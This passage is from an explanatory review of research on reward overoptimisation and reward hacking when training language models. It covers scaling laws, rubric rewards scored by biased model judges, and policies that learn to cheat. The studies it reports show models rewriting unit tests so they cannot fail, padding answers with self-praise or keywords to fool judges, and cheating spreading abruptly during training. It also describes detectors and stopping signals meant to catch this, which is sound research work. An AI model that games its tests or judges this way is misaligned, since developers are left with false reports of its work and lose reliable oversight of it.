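Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a design much like the one from 2022. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the starting policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots and sampled 600 responses to each. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and had the gold model label every pair, which produced 300,000 comparisons.

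They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, applying best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (8.0 nats) and recording the highest average gold reward at any n. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks, using ten training-set sizes.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. M, the number of comparisons, explained 57.1% and √M explained 80.3%, so returns to data clearly diminish faster than a linear or square-root curve would imply. But log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). This is unsurprising because the two functions are almost linearly related over this range. Even if the true curve were exactly √(log M), log M would explain about 99.8% of the variation.

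The difference would matter to someone planning a much larger dataset. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √(log M) predicts a further rise 59% as large as the rise from 600 to 300,000, while log M predicts one 74% as large. The test did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels.

The researchers repeated some runs with noisy labels, drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. These labels differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of cases.

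| Size of proxy | Labels | R² of √(log M), best-of-n | R² of √(log M), exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the noiseless runs. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did.

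The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. *Does RLHF Scale?* reports that both the volume and the diversity of data improve reward models. In this experiment the two rose together, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less than the curve predicts.

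All the fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test the advice developers are most likely to take from the law, which is to let the KL budget grow with log M. That advice concerns the peak's position. The smooth curve also doesn't account for the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons seen in 2022.

### Tilting in place of training

Exponential tilting, the second method in the table, stands in for reinforcement learning. Without any training, it approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty by weighting the 8,192 sampled responses by e^(r/β) and averaging their gold rewards.

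Trained policies can fall well short of this ideal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the ideal policy's gain in the reward it optimises. For the tilted policy π, log[π/π₀] equals r/β minus a constant. Its average under π is KL(π‖π₀), and its average under π₀ is −KL(π₀‖π). Subtracting one from the other removes the constant and gives

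gain = β · [ KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π) ].

The paper's claim to refute the square-root law goes too far, because the new formula reduces to that law when the reward is normally distributed. Other distributions give other curves.

In their experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while policies trained with PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same KL divergence. Tilting and best-of-n are both near-ideal ways of selecting from the same samples, so the close agreement between the last two columns of the table adds little evidence. The data law's upper bound would also apply to a trained policy if the model's assumptions held, but nobody has shown that the peaks of real training runs follow √(log M). Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels to future work.

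### Where the model and the experiment part ways

In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison. Under the theoretical model, the policy's only information about a response would then be whether it won or lost. The winner of a single noiseless comparison is on average 0.56 s above the mean, so the gain would stop at 0.56 s however many pairs the annotators compared. The test responses were also new, so strictly speaking the model predicts no gain at all.

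Real reward models improved with more data because they generalise. They can learn, for instance, that answers with working code tend to win, and apply this to answers they have never seen. The theoretical model leaves out such learning, because in it one response's reward gives no information about another's. The model could still apply if each "response" stands for a kind of answer that recurs across prompts. Comparisons between different texts would then count as repeated comparisons between the same few kinds. This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

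Generalisation could also let the gain exceed the upper bound. If the gold reward depended only on length, a few hundred comparisons might be enough to learn the rule, and after that only the KL budget would limit the gain. The fit to √(log M) is therefore better seen as a pattern suggested by the theory than as a consequence of the theorem.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less important. The gold scores for all four test prompts the researchers examined had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, yet the curves fitted well.

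### Why the gold reward levels off in theory

The gold reward fell after its peak in the 2022 experiment, but it never falls in the theoretical construction, because the proxy there is the correct expected gold reward of each response, given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. An uncompared response gets a score of μ, so choosing it over the starting policy's answers doesn't raise the proxy reward. Both rewards stay constant once the policy has found the best of the compared responses.

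Aouad and colleagues nevertheless warn that a KL budget that grows faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation. Their theorem shows only that the extra budget is useless. It does harm only if, beyond some score, answers with a higher proxy reward have a lower gold reward on average. This can happen when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, or when a reward model that favours longer answers keeps doing so for absurdly long ones. The experiment's main measure can't show whether such harm occurred, because a curve that levels off can have the same peak as one that later falls.

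### When ordinary behaviour is better than an arbitrary choice

A similar model, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026), does produce a fall. In this model, an agent's policy leads to an outcome. Outcomes have independent true rewards, as responses do in the data law, and circumstances determine which outcomes the agent can attain. The agent knows the circumstances and picks the policy with the highest proxy reward.

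Ordinary behaviour starts out better than an arbitrary outcome, which is the important difference from the data law's model. An untrained robot falls over and does no harm, whereas a very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange everything around it. Suppose a random policy leads to an acceptable outcome 90% of the time, but only one attainable outcome in 1,000 is acceptable. An agent that fully optimises an uninformative proxy in effect picks an attainable outcome at random, so its success rate drops from 90% to 0.1%. In the data law's model, every response has the same expected reward, so optimising such a proxy does no harm. Language models are more like the robot, since their ordinary answers are far better than arbitrary text.

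Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about the designers' preferences a proxy needs to be safe. In the simplest version of their model, the answer is at least

D / p_att bits,

where p_att is the probability that a given outcome is attainable and D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads at the required success rate and one that lands heads at the rate for an arbitrary goal. For rates of 50% and 0.1%, D is about 4 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The number is so large because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and the proxy has to be right about enough of them to cover every case.

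With less information, the agent can still do better than ordinary behaviour if a KL penalty keeps it close to that behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that this is possible with any positive amount of information, given a suitable proxy and penalty strength, and call the result "Goldilocks' Law". Some optimisation then helps and too much does harm, as in the 2022 curves, but the theorem doesn't show how much is best.

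Their requirement for so many bits also assumes that nothing generalises from one outcome to another. They relax this by sorting outcomes into groups with the same reward, so that the proxy needs to be right only about groups. They argue that this would hardly reduce the requirement, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome's attainability were instead independent of the others', a group of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time. The factor of a million would then shrink to about 1.6, and the proxy would need only about 6 bits.

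## Training against rubrics and model judges, 2025 and 2026

Developers can also score open-ended answers without collecting comparisons. In a rubric reward, each prompt comes with a list of written criteria, and a language model, the judge, decides which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a question about a patient's symptoms gives a weight of 3 to naming the right diagnosis, 3 to recognising an emergency and 1 to mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that gets the diagnosis and the treatment but misses the emergency earns 4/7, or 0.57.

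A rubric is easier to inspect than a learned reward model because a developer can see which criteria an answer met, but it is still a proxy. RubricHub, a collection of prompts and rubrics used for training, includes a question about a common elbow injury in small children. One criterion requires each of two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice, which a policy can do without giving better advice.

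### How a judge's biases enter the reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise largely averages out over thousands of answers, but the bias doesn't. Earlier work the paper cites found that model judges favour long answers, flattery and answers that vouch for their own quality. A judge with the last of these biases gives a higher score to an answer that ends by declaring that it meets every requirement than to an equally good answer that doesn't, and training makes such endings more common.

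A bias that raised every score equally would do no harm, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The policy can exploit only a bias towards features that vary between answers to the same prompt.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models from different companies. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, agreed with the majority on 76% of criteria. It wrongly marked 20% as met and 4% as unmet, so most of its errors favoured the policy.

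The researchers then examined 53,447 cases from training in which the judge newly marked a criterion as met and all three stronger models marked it as unmet. Three kinds of error were about equally common. The judge gave credit for meeting only part of the criterion, for a claim the answer never stated, or for covering the right topic without making the specific point. GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

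### The gold reward over training steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions from outside its training data, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers against the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's grade was the proxy reward. The grade from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much per token, was the gold reward.

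The medical test used HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult health questions with criteria written by physicians. Both rewards rose at first, but the gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The gold reward declined more steeply for a second policy, which was trained on science rubrics and tested on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. It peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 22 points, to about 46%, by step 600.

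The medical decline is only about 3 points, and taking the highest of 30 evaluations as the peak exaggerates it slightly. The science decline is far too large for this effect to explain. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge couldn't make its score fall while the proxy score rises, though a bias that grew as the answers changed could. The answers from late in training suggest a real loss of quality, because they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

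In a similar experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the decline depended on the judge. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. Three stronger models also checked the medical criteria that each judge had newly accepted. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one.

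A better judge can't repair a flawed rubric, however. Models that graded with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge, but models that judged without the rubric preferred the policy from before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so an extra claim could raise the score, and a false one didn't lower it unless a criterion covered it. A gold reward based on rubrics can miss this damage, so the curves that Yang and colleagues measured may understate it.

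Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking midway through, within 100 steps of when the stronger models' grades peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

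### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the decline with rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt share the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one from a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other from four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second loses it 6% of the time. Answers that depend on one criterion therefore get a noisier training signal, which might slow the learning of shortcuts.

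The average lead is still the same for both answers, so dropout doesn't make the shortcut less rewarding on average. The hidden criteria also differ between prompts, so a template that satisfies "well-organised" everywhere still earns credit on about half the prompts at every step, and much of the noise averages out across them. Yang and colleagues offer the noise argument only as an intuition.

The table gives the highest gold reward in each run and the average over steps 400 to 600.

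| Policy size | Criteria hidden | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 8 billion | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | None | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 4 billion | 30% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 62.6% | 47.0% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 63.4% | 43.7% |
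| 1.7 billion | None | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 30% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 36.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 50% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

Dropout mostly reduces the decline after the peak and barely changes the peak itself. Stopping training at the peak would help far more. On science questions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter policy scored 67.5% at its best checkpoint, 10 points above the best dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't practically measure the gold reward during training.

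The medical gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. Late in training, the first run averaged 26.2%, 3 points above the ordinary policy, and the second averaged 23.1%, about the same as the ordinary policy. The science gains at 4 and 8 billion parameters are larger, up to 7 points, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

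Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the policy still earns credit for a shortcut as long as one copy remains. If half the criteria are hidden, two copies are both hidden only about a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to a half. In the main comparison, this grouping improved the late gold reward by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of size and subject. The largest gain came from the medical policy that the researchers trained twice, and in its other pair of runs, dropout without grouping did better.

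### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit them. Wang and colleagues avoided this by planting one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a reward equal to a clean judge's rubric score, between 0 and 1, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The clean score served as the gold reward. On a small sample of answers, it differed by 0.095 on average from the grades given by two of the researchers.

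They tested four features on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step. This step marks an early stage of hacking, because at an average bonus of 0.10, the middle threshold, only a fifth of the answers had the feature.

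| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (range over thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Praise of its own answer | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
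| VerInstruct | Praise of its own answer | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a model starts exploiting a bias sooner if the feature already tends to accompany good answers, because rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common. Within each dataset, hacking began in exactly the order this predicts, but with only three runs per dataset the evidence is thin. How often a feature occurs at the start may matter as much. Wang and colleagues give rarity as the likely reason two of the eight runs showed no hacking.

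Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In the run that rewarded "feel free", the share of answers with the phrase rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The share with the three-part structure took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, probably because the policy was less able to produce it. When asked directly for that structure, the policy succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier. When "feel free" was rewarded, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

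Self-praise appeared last but harmed performance most. Training on HealthBench raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs without access to the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at several steps, and narrows the search to the steps where the shortcut spreads. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and most of the total error came from the run with the three-part structure. A simpler monitor that assessed each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when it had access to the reward. The test covered only runs that contained hacking, so it doesn't show how often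 the detector would raise a false alarm.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's errors on the best answers matter most. Measure gold reward by an answer's rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the gold reward of the answer at proxy rank u. The ideal policy under a KL penalty then has an average gold reward of

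∫ g(u)·e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The KL divergence depends only on β, so the formula isolates the effect of misranking. At β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.3 nats, and 63% of the policy's answers come from the tenth that the proxy ranks highest, with less than 1% from the half it ranks lowest. The table shows the effect of a proxy that ranks part of the answers in reverse order.

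| Answers ranked in reverse | Gold reward at 0.6 nats | Gold reward at 1.3 nats | Limit as KL grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Worst half | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Best half | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Best tenth | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Errors in ranking the worst answers hardly matter, but reversing the order of the best half eventually cancels the whole gain. Reversing only the best tenth does little harm, because the answers it moves to the top are still better than 90% of the rest. Quality falls steeply only when poor answers reach the top of the proxy's ranking, as padded ones can. Accuracy therefore matters most on the answers that the proxy scores highest, whether or not they are good.

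In the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. For one medical question, it added a criterion that the answer should say the patient needed urgent imaging. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each version of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 also supplied the gold reward by choosing between the policy's answers and those of a fixed opponent.

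| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

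Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rubric and GPT-4.1 ranked the same answer higher. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric with accuracy below 50% wasn't necessarily worse than guessing.

Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the cleanest test of the theory. The great pair made the rubric more accurate on stronger answers and slightly less accurate on weaker ones, and it produced the better policy. With four pairs, accuracy improved on both kinds of answer, so the further gains are weaker evidence of which kind matters.

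In longer runs on health and finance, policies peaked early and then declined rapidly when trained on the original rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair. Refining the rubrics with four diverse pairs delayed this overoptimisation until late in training but did not prevent it.

### Gaming a judge without training

Reward hacking can occur when a prompt, rather than a model's weights, is optimised against a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-checking system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another, the checker, to raise the checker's test scores. A judge compared the checker's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The rewriting model found that the judge favoured certain keywords, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with standard text full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose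 from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the checker became no better at finding problems.

The case shows how a judge's weakness can produce a large apparent gain, but the exact size of the jump means little. The test sets of this kind had at most 19 cases. In a set that small, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. No number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates must cover different numbers of cases.

### How the curves compare with those of 2022

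The gold reward rises and falls with rubrics much as it did with the reward models of 2022, but the new curves run over training steps instead of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps when they used no KL penalty. If that held here too, their reinforcement-learning formula would predict the speed of the decline. At the peak, the bracket a − b·log d equals b, so at x times the peak's distance the policy keeps a share

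x · (1 − log x)

of its peak gain. The weak-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues continued from its peak at step 200 to step 450, which makes x = 2.25. The formula predicts that 43% of the gain would remain, but 75% did. The two would agree if d had grown by about 80% after the peak, instead of the 125% that the step count implies. A curve over steps can't show whether the distance grew more slowly or the formula fails for rubric rewards.

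The gold reward was correct by definition in 2022, but in most of the rubric studies it is a score from a stronger judge, which can share the biases of the judge used in training.

None of these studies fits a formula with coefficients to its gold curve. Raychev and colleagues fitted a trend for judge size, but their judges compared stories instead of grading them against criteria. The law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applies to proxies learned from comparisons. A developer who trains against a rubric therefore has to look for the gold curve's peak during the run, either by scoring outputs with a better judge at regular intervals or by using a substitute, such as the stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

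## Training against tests and checkers: when cheating begins, 2025 and 2026

A program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with the known one doesn't favour long or flattering answers. It applies the same rule to every output, however unusual, and no wrong answer can outscore a right one. Training on verifiable rewards therefore assumes that the reward represents the real goal, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*. For mathematics problems with a known answer, they consider the reward and the goal nearly identical.

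In programming, a model can more easily earn the reward without solving the problem. Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so code that special-cases those inputs can pass. An agent with access to the test files may also be able to alter the tests. Training reinforces such outputs as strongly as honest solutions because they earn the same reward.

### Cheating on a puzzle with a known answer

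Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which the true reward is easy to compute exactly. The policy gets several numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after the policy's edits. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

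Only two of eight open models trained with GRPO learned to cheat, although all eight had access to the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the honest models before reinforcement learning on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats, which the filter could not remove because a successful cheat also passes the test. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but in several of them cheating rose sharply within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached hack rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

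One of those smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B, was less resistant when a larger share of the examples contained cheating. When 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples did, its hack rate rose to about 80% in every case, and the rise began earlier at higher shares. The share of cheating examples apparently mattered more than their number, since 5% is only 100 examples, fewer than the 190 that had little effect on the same model.

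Cheating can also displace the ability to solve problems honestly. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. In best-of-n selection with a pass-or-fail checker, by contrast, the true reward only levels off. The study is preliminary and covers a single model.

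### Three phases

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed the change step by step. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The policy could overwrite the test function, but the prompt never suggested doing so. Training went through three phases:

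- *Failed attempts (steps 0 to 10).* Many outputs rewrote the tests from the very first step. But the new tests still contained real checks, which the policy's own solutions failed.
- *Return to honest solving (steps 10 to 25).* Rewriting the tests had earned little, so it became rarer. The policy tried to solve the problems, mostly without success.
- *Successful hacking (from about step 25).* The policy rewrote the tests again, this time so that they could not fail, and this behaviour soon dominated.

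The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. A developer who checked the run at step 20 would have seen cheating decline and might have concluded that training had stopped it.

After 200 training steps, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9% when they could alter the tests. When they could not, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9%. In that same setting, versions trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

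Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts in the middle phase taught the policy what a passing output looks like, which then made its cheating more effective. A simpler explanation is that the policy occasionally wrote a test that could not fail, received the full reward and repeated what had worked. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Making honest reward scarcer

Wu and Tang suspected that the third phase begins because honest solutions earn too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase. Llama solved fewer of these problems and still entered it.

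Easier problems may differ in other ways, so a second experiment limited the honest reward directly by letting only a fixed number of correct solutions contribute to the update at each step. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 shortened the middle phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. Each step used 256 attempts, so the limit of 50 had no effect until about 20% of them were correct, while the limit of 10 took effect at about 4%.

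The way GRPO scores answers helps to explain the result. Suppose that passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, and that a share p of the answers to one prompt passes. The group's mean reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the normalised score of a passing answer is

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p).

A cheat scores 3.9 if it is the only one of 16 answers to pass, but 0.9 if eight honest solutions also pass. It therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement when the policy can't solve the problem.

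Finished models also cheat more when honest work is harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. Each task had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones, and all 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the hard versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that hacking also increased with difficulty for most of five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither study trained the models, so their results support the link between difficulty and cheating but not the mechanism in GRPO.

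### Why the rise is S-shaped

A simple model shows why cheating can spread so abruptly. For each problem, the policy either cheats, with probability h, or makes an honest attempt. A cheat always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and earns q on average. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of an approach by e^(η × its average reward) and rescales, where η is the strength of the update. The odds of cheating, h/(1 − h), then grow by a factor of e^(η(1 − q)) at every step. If h₀ is the starting probability, then after t steps

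log[ h/(1 − h) ] = log[ h₀/(1 − h₀) ] + η(1 − q)·t.

The log-odds rise in a straight line, so h follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first because there are few cheats to reinforce. Growth is fastest when both approaches are common, because cheats are then frequent and still do better than the average output. It slows near the end because almost every output passes, so cheating no longer has an advantage over the group.

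The table uses invented values: the policy cheats in one output in 1,000 at the start, η = 0.1, and the problems are too hard to solve honestly (q = 0). The last column is the smallest distance d from the starting policy at which the policy can cheat that often.

| Step | Share of outputs that cheat | Smallest possible d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 23 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 46 | 9% | 0.57 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.66 |
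| 92 | 91% | 2.44 |
| 115 | 99% | 2.60 |

At least one experiment showed about this speed. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the phrase "feel free" in their rubric runs, the log-odds of it appearing rose by about 0.1 per step.

Setting h to one half gives the onset step:

onset = log[ (1 − h₀)/h₀ ] / ( η(1 − q) ).

In the example, the onset comes at step 69. Starting with ten times as many cheats brings it forward only to step 46. If half of the honest attempts succeeded, it would come at step 138. The model is crude, since q changes during training and a cheat on one problem may not work on another. But it agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that hacking starts earlier when honest reward is scarcer.

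The gold reward in the 2022 experiments changed much more gradually. A learned reward model has many small errors, which a policy can exploit to different degrees on different prompts, so the average probably combines many separate rises. A loophole in a test can give the full reward for one behaviour that works on almost every problem. The resulting sudden change resembles the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues saw between agents of different sizes, but it occurs within a single training run.

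The horizontal axis also adds to the contrast. In the table, the policy covers about 70% of its total distance between steps 46 and 92, so the same rise looks more gradual when plotted against d than against training steps. The 2022 curves would look smooth on either axis, since d grew at a roughly steady rate during training.

A weak KL penalty does little to prevent the rise in cheating. Going from cheating once in 1,000 outputs to cheating every time requires a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. Wu and Tang used a penalty strength of β = 0.001, so a divergence of that size lowered the reward by 0.007 points, while passing the tests raised it by 3.

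### Predicting the onset step

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a training run begins, when hacking will start. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. Most of their experiments use LeetCode problems with a loophole that lets the policy supply its own tests.

SimHack doesn't train a language model. It simulates how often one would behave in three ways:

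1. For each problem, estimate how often the starting policy solves it, hacks it or does something else.
2. Take the problems in the order planned for the real run, and draw random outcomes from these probabilities.
3. Score each outcome relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does. Use the scores to change the log-odds of solving and hacking on every problem, including those outside the current batch.
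4. Continue to the end of the planned run, and repeat the whole simulation 100 times to obtain a range of onset steps.

The researchers used ten small runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to estimate the size of the changes in step 3, such as how much a rewarded hack on one problem increases hacking on the others. They then predicted when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, each a combination of problem order, learning rate and number of outputs per problem.

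They also ran each recipe ten times with different random seeds. To see how well real runs predict one another, they repeatedly split these ten runs in half and used the median onset in one half to predict the median in the other. The table gives the average error of both methods.

| Training recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
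| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most often hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 outputs per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 outputs per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Onset therefore varies widely even when only the random seed changes. The median of five real runs is noisy, while 100 simulations average out most of this variation. The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that hardly any of those runs reached the onset, because the researchers recorded the last step of training as the onset for runs that never reached it. Excluding the lower learning rate, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

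SimHack was barely better than five real runs at predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach the onset, with an average loss of 7.9% compared with 8.3%. That prediction is the more useful one for a developer who wants to stop training in time.

Some of the variation probably comes from when the first hacks appear. If the starting policy hacks once in 1,000 outputs, a batch of 256 has only a 23% chance of containing a hack, so reinforcement may begin at the first step or the tenth. A batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance. This fits the finding that sampling more outputs per problem can make hacking begin earlier.

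### Why the starting rate isn't enough

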